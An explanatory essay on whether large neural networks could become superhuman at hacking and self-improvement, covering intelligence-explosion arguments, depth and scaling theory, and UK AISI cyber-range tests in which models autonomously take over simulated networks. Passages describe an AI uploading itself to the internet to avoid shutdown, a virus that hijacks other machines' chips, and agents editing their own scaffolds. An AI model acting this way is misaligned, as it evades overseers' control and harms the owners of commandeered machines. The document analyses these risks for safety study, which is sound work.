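# Could a very large neural network become superhuman at modifying itself and at hacking?

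## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

The idea of a self-improving machine is nearly as old as the field of artificial intelligence. A machine that designs machines better than people do can design an improved version of itself, which can then do the same. Today the idea concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Proponents argue that a large enough network, with enough layers of abstraction, could outdo people at breaking into computers and at improving itself, and that nothing physical would limit it because it is software. Sceptics doubt that this can happen, or that it will happen soon.

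### Networks, weights and agents

A neural network is a formula. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called it "a fairly simple mathematical expression" with many knobs. The knobs are the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. An input, such as a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. A layer is one step of computation. It multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes the resulting list as its input. Layer k computes h(k) = f(W(k) · h(k−1)), where h(k−1) is the incoming list, W(k) is the layer's table of weights, and f is the non-linear function. Without f, two multiplications in a row would amount to one multiplication by a different table, so a hundred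 layers could compute no more than one layer can.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, starting from random values. For a language model, the program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program measures the error, which is large when the network gave the actual next word a low probability. It uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Researchers use "compute" to mean the calculation this takes and, by extension, the chips that perform it.

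Developers usually add a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, they call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the essayist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with a good part of the recent gains in those two fields.

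The result is a program that works although no one designed its inner workings. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking described a network as a list of billions of numbers whose meaning is an unsolved scientific problem. This matters for self-modification because a model with access to its own weights has the same unexplained list that its makers have.

On its own, a trained language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program around it, the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Suppose someone asks the agent to fix a faulty program. The model writes a command to run the program's tests, the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the model's text, and the model uses the error message to write its next command. This repeats until the tests pass. The model's weights usually stay fixed, and anything the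 agent learns while working is stored in that running text or in files it has saved.

### Two ways to add layers

"Adding layers of abstraction" can mean making the network deeper. In a network trained on photographs, the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts, and the last ones to whole objects, so deeper layers tend to be more abstract. But engineers only add an untrained layer. What it learns to represent depends on the training, and may not be useful. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, described the approach in a talk as "stacking more layers, throwing more compute and data in", with the expectation that this would produce more sophisticated behaviour.

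A network's size, measured in connections, may however be a poor guide to what it can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the television programme 60 Minutes that humans have about 100 trillion neural connections and the biggest chatbots about one trillion (Fortune, 2023). He nonetheless thought that the chatbots' connections probably held much more knowledge.

The phrase can also mean leaving the network unchanged and building software on top of it, such as tools, a memory, or a program that splits a job among many copies of the model. Programmers use "abstraction layer" in roughly this sense, for code that hides the details of the code beneath it. Forecasters often combine the two meanings. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, in which many respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with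 some tweaks and a scaffold to make it an agent. A smaller group thought larger breakthroughs would have to come first.

The difference matters in practice for self-modification. A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit code can edit its scaffold during a working session. A deeper network has to be trained, which takes data, chips and time.

### Hacking and self-modification

Hacking means gaining control of a computer or its data without the owner's permission. The main technical work is finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and then writing an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. An intruder often has to use several exploits in sequence, unnoticed, before reaching anything of value. A system modifies itself when it changes its own weights, scaffold or training process, or designs a successor. It is superhuman at hacking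 or self-modification if it does better than the best human specialists at a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a program that finds more flaws than any expert when it has the source code may still fail to break into a guarded network.

Recursive self-improvement means using improved AI to improve AI further. AI companies disagree about what counts. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some apply the term to any use of AI to help improve models, and others only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. The first kind is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

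Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. When a model helps to design its successor, a company, its staff, its chips and a series of models together produce the better model, rather than one program changing itself. The alarming version of the claim requires this to happen without the staff.

Hacking and self-improvement can be considered together because both are software work, which an agent can do from a command line without a body. Both also give quick feedback, since the agent can check whether an exploit opened the machine or a change to the training code lowered the error. Feedback can come faster in hacking. An exploit may take seconds to try, while the anonymous computational neuroscientist in Gates's *Interview with cvgig* estimated in 2022 that a state-of-the-art training run might take weeks. Researchers can run small experiments much faster, but the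 results may not carry over to large models.

Each ability could also strengthen the other, because better AI research makes better hackers, and hackers can steal compute for more research. Clark's newsletter on AI research, *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype that steals compute. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a computer virus that uses freely downloadable AI models to break into machines, then runs the models on those machines' graphics chips to work out how to infect more. The virus does not train the models on the stolen chips, so it makes more copies of itself without becoming more capable.

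### From Good's machine to four premises

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In the 1965 passage that Salvaggio quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

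Good's conclusion follows mostly from his definition, since a machine defined as better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. His argument gives no reason to expect that people will build the first such machine, and "even better" doesn't specify how much better the next machines would be or what resources the improvement would take.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In his account, the process can start with a less capable system, a "seed AI" that is just good enough at improving itself to set off further improvements.

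In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a numerical example of the loop. An AI as able as Einstein starts out making forty breakthroughs in AI research a year, or one every nine days, and reprograms itself after each. Each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by about a tenth. If the AI starts on 1 January, it makes its first breakthrough around 10 January, its second on the 18th and its third on the 25th. By 20 March it is making one a day, and by late on 29 March one a second.

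This growth is faster than exponential, though Alexander calls it exponential. The waits of 9, 8.1, 7.29 days and so on form a geometric series that adds up to 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, so in theory infinitely many breakthroughs happen within three months. This result depends on the ratio of each wait to the one before, here 0.9. If each breakthrough also took 12 per cent more work than the last, because the easy ideas go first, the ratio would be 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008. Each wait would then be slightly longer than the one before, and growth would not run away. Alexander presented the runaway loop as one possibility among others, and expected it to stop at "some physical limit".

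The same text also includes the hacking part of the argument, that a superintelligence with an internet connection might write a virus that fills the spare memory of the world's computers with pieces of itself. By 2022 people were making the argument in machine learning terms. Gates described a general AI that could buy more compute, construct datasets and refine its own code, and a year later Hinton told 60 Minutes that systems might eventually write code to modify themselves.

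Applied to neural networks, the argument needs four premises. Each has a doubt beside it.

1. Scale brings ability: a network with more layers and weights, trained on more data with more compute, can do things that smaller ones cannot. The doubt is that the gains may level off. Scaling laws, the measured formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute to its prediction error, are also not formulas for skill at hacking or research.
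2. Hacking and AI research are learnable: training can carry a network past the best specialists in both. But training works best where a program can check the answer, and nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question was worth asking.
3. Improvements compound: each gain in ability brings the next one sooner. The next one may also be harder to find, as in the altered sum above.
4. Software escapes physical limits: a program can copy itself and needs no laboratory or factory. Yet every copy needs chips and electricity, and these belong to somebody.

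Superhuman hacking needs only the first two premises. A human team could make a model the best hacker in the world through ordinary training, without the model ever improving itself. Runaway self-improvement also needs the third premise, and the claim that nothing physical would slow it needs the fourth. Good evidence about hacking is therefore much weaker evidence about self-improvement than pairing the two suggests.

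There is a further difficulty between the second premise and the third. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on an AI discussion forum, grants that machine-learning research is easy to check, and that a model might become superhuman at improving models in the ways people improve them now. But Ruthenis believes current methods allow unlimited progress only on tasks whose results are easy to check. If so, faster research with those methods would only reach the same limit sooner. A proponent can reasonably reply that the AI might discover better methods, but this would require the sort of open-ended research whose results are hardest to check. The problem largely doesn't apply to hacking, because a working break-in is among the easiest results to verify.

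### How AI researchers answered in 2022

In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's summary page, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and five were chosen on outside recommendation. The *AI Risk Discussions* website later published 83 of the transcripts.

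Gates's question about general AI was close to the first premise. Gates described the progress from 2012 to the language model GPT-3, supposed that money, talent, algorithms and hardware would keep coming, and asked whether this would ever produce a system that could do the job of a chief executive or a scientist. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that advanced AI would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). Another 22% of all the researchers said it would never arrive, most commonly because they could not see it happening based on current progress.

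Some researchers raised more fundamental objections, telling Gates that human biology or creativity was special, that AI would need a body, that deep learning would have to give way to something new, or that science would first have to understand the brain. A few found it very strange that something as smart as humans could make something smarter than humans, which denies Good's starting point. Gates answered those who appealed to creativity that evolution had made humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. His answer also counters the objection about making something smarter than oneself, since evolution produced humans without having any intelligence.

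The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* made the most careful case against scaling. The neuroscientist agreed that AI capabilities were growing exponentially, but said that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so early growth cannot show whether the curve will flatten. Each small advance takes many steps, and a failure at any of them could limit progress. What a network learns is also limited by the size and quality of its data and the length of its training. Further progress might require new hardware with circuits that behave like neurons, and systems that learn and perceive at the same time. The neuroscientist also worried that nobody understands what trained networks are doing, because a field that advances without understanding struggles to find a way forward when progress stops. Gates countered that OpenAI and DeepMind had got surprising results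 largely by making models bigger. The neuroscientist remained "just skeptical, I guess", but allowed that more computing power might fix the problems.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, took the third premise seriously but had doubts about the fourth. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he listed among his fears a runaway event of "machines making themselves more powerful". But he expected the first AI more useful than an average worker to be too expensive to dominate humanity completely, perhaps because it would need a huge data centre. He thought this would change quickly once compute became cheap.

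Neither conversation turned to hacking. Gates's core questions were about the arrival of general AI, whether such systems would do what their designers intended, and whether they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The closest they came to hacking was on the last question, when some respondents said that people could physically stop an AI. Gates replied that a system with human-level reasoning might foresee this and upload itself to the internet, where it would be much harder to stop. This reply assumes that the system would have the skill to get onto other people's machines and enough computing capacity to run there.

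The interviews are a limited measure of expert opinion, even on scaling. The response rate was very low, which Gates said had biased the sample. Many answers were first reactions, because most of the researchers drawn from the conferences had not thought much about the world fifty years ahead, as Gates noted in the comments on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The main round of interviews also ended before April and May 2022, when several new models gave Gates more confidence that scaling worked. The most common reason for answering "never" was an observation about the systems of early 2022, so its strength depends on how representative those systems are.

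## Do larger and deeper networks gain new abilities?

The weakest form of the premise that scale brings ability is a theorem. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, meaning one whose output never jumps when its input changes only slightly. This might suggest that some network must be good at hacking, if hacking amounts to a function from what is on the screen to the next command.

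### The universal approximation theorem

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives George Cybenko's version of the theorem, which covers networks with a single hidden layer. A hidden layer is a set of units between the input and the output, each of which computes one number. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε greater than zero, some network F with one hidden layer satisfies |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x.

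It is easy to see why with one input. A unit can act as a step, giving 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Adding up steps of different heights produces a staircase, and a staircase with enough steps stays close to any curve. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1 and the error may be at most 0.01, 100 units are enough.

The number of units needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A similar construction divides the space of possible inputs into cells of width δ and needs roughly (1/δ)^d units, where d is the number of inputs. With cells of width 0.1, two inputs need about 100 units. A ten-by-ten-pixel picture has 100 inputs and needs about 10^100 units, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some functions need far fewer. Mukherjee and Talukdar also describe a 1993 result by Andrew Barron, who found a class of well-behaved functions for which the error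 shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of units. Halving the error then takes four times as many units, however many inputs there are. Nobody knows whether expert hacking or AI research is closer to Barron's functions or to those that need exponentially many units.

A sceptic could also answer that the right weights may exist without training ever finding them. Cybenko's proof doesn't involve training. Building the staircase requires the correct value of f at every step, which makes it little more than a lookup table, and nobody has such a table for superhuman hacking. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials, which are sums of powers such as x² and x³, can also approximate any continuous function, but nobody expects a polynomial to become a hacker. So the theorem answers the objection that networks are the wrong kind of thing to represent a skill, but it gives no reason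 to expect the skill to appear. It also gives no reason to add more layers, since it requires only one hidden layer.

### What depth adds

The mathematical case for more layers is that they can save an enormous number of units. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved this with a tent-shaped function. It doubles any number up to one half, and above one half it gives twice the distance to 1:

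f(z) = 2z for 0 ≤ z ≤ 1/2, and f(z) = 2(1 − z) for 1/2 < z ≤ 1.

Applying f repeatedly to its own output, starting from 0.3, gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The graph of f has one peak, and the graph of f(f(z)) has two, because the inner f rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, and the outer f rises and falls once during each of those stretches. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so k applications give 2^(k−1) peaks. Twenty applications give 524,288 peaks, in a zigzag of 1,048,576 straight pieces.

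A deep network can do this with very little. If each unit replaces negative numbers with zero, two units are enough for one tent, since f(z) = 2·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − 1/2) for any z between 0 and 1. The next layer takes that combination as its input and does the same again. Twenty layers of two units, 40 units in all, therefore compute the whole zigzag. (Telgarsky uses a third unit for each tent, which makes 60, but the network can do without it because the tent is never negative.)

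A network with one hidden layer has to build the same zigzag by adding its units together. Each unit's graph has a single bend, so a sum of m units has at most m bends. The zigzag has 1,048,575 bends, so the network needs at least that many units. Allowing an approximation doesn't help much. The zigzag has about a million stretches where it stays above or below one half. By Telgarsky's counting argument, a one-layer network with 100,000 units would be on the wrong side of one half throughout at least 40% of them.

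Telgarsky proved more generally that, for every whole number k, there is a network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units that no k-layer network can approximate well unless it has more than 2^k units. Even one extra layer can greatly reduce the number of units needed. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir constructed a fairly simple function that a small network with two hidden layers can express. For the same function, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

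These results are about carefully chosen functions. Telgarsky also proved that deep networks of moderate size cannot closely fit most arbitrary functions. If enough points are labeled 0 or 1 at random, then with high probability every setting of the weights gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. Depth helps when a function has structure, especially when later steps build on the results of earlier ones. Software plausibly has such structure, since programs consist of routines that call other routines, but this is an analogy, and nobody has proved that depth helps with hacking.

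Telgarsky also wrote down the tent network's weights directly, and training might well fail to find them. The twentieth output changes about a million times as fast as the input, so a tiny change to an early weight scrambles the result. A training program that works by small adjustments therefore gets little information about which adjustments would help.

The number of layers matters less in language models than this theory might suggest. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared networks of many shapes and found that, for a given number of weights, performance changed little over a wide range from deep and narrow to shallow and wide. Performance depended mainly on the total number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of compute.

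### What ten times the compute buys

Scaling laws are about prediction error, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the word a 50% chance and 2.3 if it gave 10%. The average over a long text is the model's loss. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

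Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With this exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that companies had been making their models too big for the data they trained them on. They recommended increasing weights and data in equal proportion. Their formula for the loss is

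L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove.

Hoffmann's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times as many weights and tokens, or 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86, and the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. A hundred times the original compute would raise it to 16.3%.

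This looks like a small gain, and a sceptic could fairly say the loss is levelling off, but the limit it approaches is very demanding. A model with no avoidable error would predict each next step in an expert's proof or program as well as anyone could from the text so far. We can't tell from the formula whether removing the last few hundredths of loss would produce the interesting abilities.

Chinchilla was also an early sign that a model's performance depends on more than its size. It did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and took about the same compute to train.

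### Why lower error does not tell which abilities will appear

Early language models' scores are strong evidence that scale helps. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-3, which had a similar design and more than a hundred times as many weights, scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The next gains were small, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1, but this doesn't mean that progress was ending. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

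Loss doesn't max out as easily as a benchmark score, but it is an average over all the test text. If one token in 10,000 is about exploits, and the model is as uncertain about those tokens as about the rest, then halving the loss on them would lower the average by only 0.005%, which nobody would notice.

Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying improvement is smooth. If a break-in takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. A tester who only counted successful break-ins would see almost none and then a sudden jump. The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes would do better at each of these accuracy levels, which makes the timing of the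 jump even harder to predict from the loss.

In retrospect, models with lower loss have had greater abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses on code from its own codebase, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. But Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). So we can't use a scaling law to predict or rule out a superhuman hacker at the next size up.

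### What has driven recent gains

The losses are from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's losses. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart lists many of the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so their losses can't be compared.

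| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Neither size nor text-prediction loss would have correctly ranked the scores of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The first three predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was larger and predicted text better than all three, but scored 12 points lower than o3.

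Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which only works if the model already succeeds occasionally. If a pretrained model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts yield about ten good solutions to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, 1,000 attempts almost certainly yield none. So pretraining still determines much of what reinforcement learning can achieve. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, and the later training as letting it access that knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly regards the other methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

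The other factor is how long the network computes when it is used. A network with 100 layers performs 100 steps in sequence to choose one token, whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model such as o1 writes out its working before it answers, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If a 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens of working, it performs a million steps before answering.

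In Telgarsky's example, a network that computed the tent only once could produce the whole zigzag if its output were fed back in nineteen times. A model that reasons in text gains some of the same advantage, although it has to fit its intermediate results into words. It can effectively become deeper without added layers, but it needs the extra computation every time it is used.

The timing fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best index score grew almost twice as fast as before, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's models sped up then (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that they were benefiting from the same advances later. Others attribute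 this second speed-up to AI agents helping with the research. Either cause would make the index rise faster, so the index can't show which explanation is right.

Pretraining then started to improve quickly again. OpenAI's loss had hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Since early 2026 it has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test text was small. Anthropic measured its loss separately and also found a faster fall in 2026, which makes an artefact less likely. Growth in the index scores hasn't sped up nearly as much, though, so a faster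 fall in loss doesn't bring an equal speed-up in ability.

Anthropic's new models seem to be better predictors mostly because of better algorithms, not because they are much bigger. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so compute per model grew less than fivefold in many cases over more than three years of rapid progress. Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

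The figure may be less significant than it looks. It includes reinforcement learning but applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to McCandlish, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper and now works at Anthropic, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, the other companies may depend more on size. Even 10^26 operations is about 170 times the computation used to train Chinchilla.

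Scale and algorithms are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a new network design saves about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations, but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The larger gain depends on the compute as well as the algorithm. Finding such improvements also takes compute, because researchers have to test them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

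The first premise, that a large enough network will gain new abilities, therefore needs rewording. It fairly describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but not the step from GPT-4o to o3 or much of what Anthropic did in 2026. People found better ways to train and use networks, and the networks gained abilities without growing in proportion. This makes self-improvement more plausible in one respect, since an AI could discover a better training method but would need people to build a bigger data centre.

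### Do the sceptics' arguments hold up?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. In its survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known case for this view. He argues that a model that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 1,000-token answer has about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of avoiding such an error. He also argues that text provides little knowledge compared with what a small child sees and touches. He wants architectures that learn from video and other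 sensory data, predict what happens next in abstract terms instead of word by word or pixel by pixel, and use these predictions to plan. Other sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, want to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

The evidence so far goes against LeCun's argument from accumulating errors. One bad step can ruin a long mathematical proof, yet models that write one token at a time produced groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his argument relies on errors being permanent. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, and reinforcement learning rewards them when this leads to the right answer. Agents can also discover errors in their code by running it.

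The argument about data is stronger. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than twenty thousand years to read at eight hours a day, and people become experts on far less. The loss figures are no evidence that models now learn as efficiently as people do. This inefficiency may not matter much for hacking, because an agent can practice on test systems and see which attacks work. It matters more for research, where feedback is slower. If LeCun is right that understanding the physical world takes a different architecture, language models may remain bad at that while becoming extremely good with software.

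Whether the 76% were right depends on what they meant by "current approaches". If they meant making the same models bigger, the evidence mostly supports them, because GPT-4.5 was bigger and performed worse than o3. If they meant that neural networks trained to predict text would have to be replaced, the results of 2026 are strong evidence against them. OpenAI's score on Anthropic's index rose from 149 with o3 to 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a larger gain than from GPT-4o to o3, and the company was still starting from a text predictor. The survey also asked about general intelligence, which is much harder to achieve than being the best in the world at one kind of software work.

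## Are AI systems better than people at finding and exploiting software flaws?

By late 2026 the best AI models could take over a carefully secured test network without human help and build working attacks on Chrome, Safari and Linux. There is less evidence on whether they outperform the best human specialists, because most tests have involved AI systems alone rather than AI systems and human hackers attacking the same target.

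### How an attack proceeds and why a model can learn it

An attack on a company's network usually has several stages. The attacker finds out which machines and programs the company uses, then gets into one of the machines through a flaw or a stolen password. That machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker tries to gain more rights on it, such as an administrator's, and uses them to reach other machines. The attack succeeds when one of these gives access to the data or controls the attacker wanted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a simulated attack with milestones of this kind, from reconnaissance to full takeover of the network.

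A computer can check whether each stage of a hack succeeded, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. For example, a tester can put a secret string of characters in a file that only an administrator can open. If the model reports the string, it has gained an administrator's rights.

Failed attempts also have almost no consequences on a practice machine, though on a live network they might set off an alarm. Public code collections also provide a great deal of relevant training material, because they contain the history of each program's repairs, with the flawed version next to the corrected one.

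Automatic feedback helps after training too. OpenAI describes how engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to build a laboratory for fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. The system used measurements of which parts of the code the inputs had reached to decide where to search next. The engineers set the goals and refined the prompts, and the laboratory was ready in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that building it by hand would take at least several weeks.

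### Measuring hacking in hours of human work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest series of measurements. According to the UK government, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Also in 2025, a model for the first time completed an expert-level task, which requires up to ten years of experience.

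AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures capability more finely, using the time a human expert would need for each task. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. This is stricter than the usual time horizon, which uses 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

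In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon almost six times as long in a year. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above even the faster trend.

The test was also too easy to show the models' limits. Its six longest tasks would take an expert between eight and twelve hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If a model's success rate doesn't fall on the longest tasks available, the test can't show at what length it would fall to 80%. AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, and without this limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate any horizon.

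These results show that a model can do what an expert does in a long working day, but not that it can do anything an expert can't, because a human finished every task that has a measured human time. AISI had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

The tasks in that test are self-contained. To test whole attacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported at the time that the model couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. A later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six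 of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Both ranges were easier than a well-run company's network. AISI's staff had arranged flaws to form a route through each one. Neither had people defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike the previous range, has no planted attack route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

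AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which rules out luck as an explanation for its solving the range at all. It might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times out of twelve.

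Much of the press coverage compared the five months AISI took to design, build and secure Zero Energy with the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building the test with passing it. The typical run also took three times as long as the fastest. To show that the model was faster than people, AISI would have to give a team of specialists the same network and starting position.

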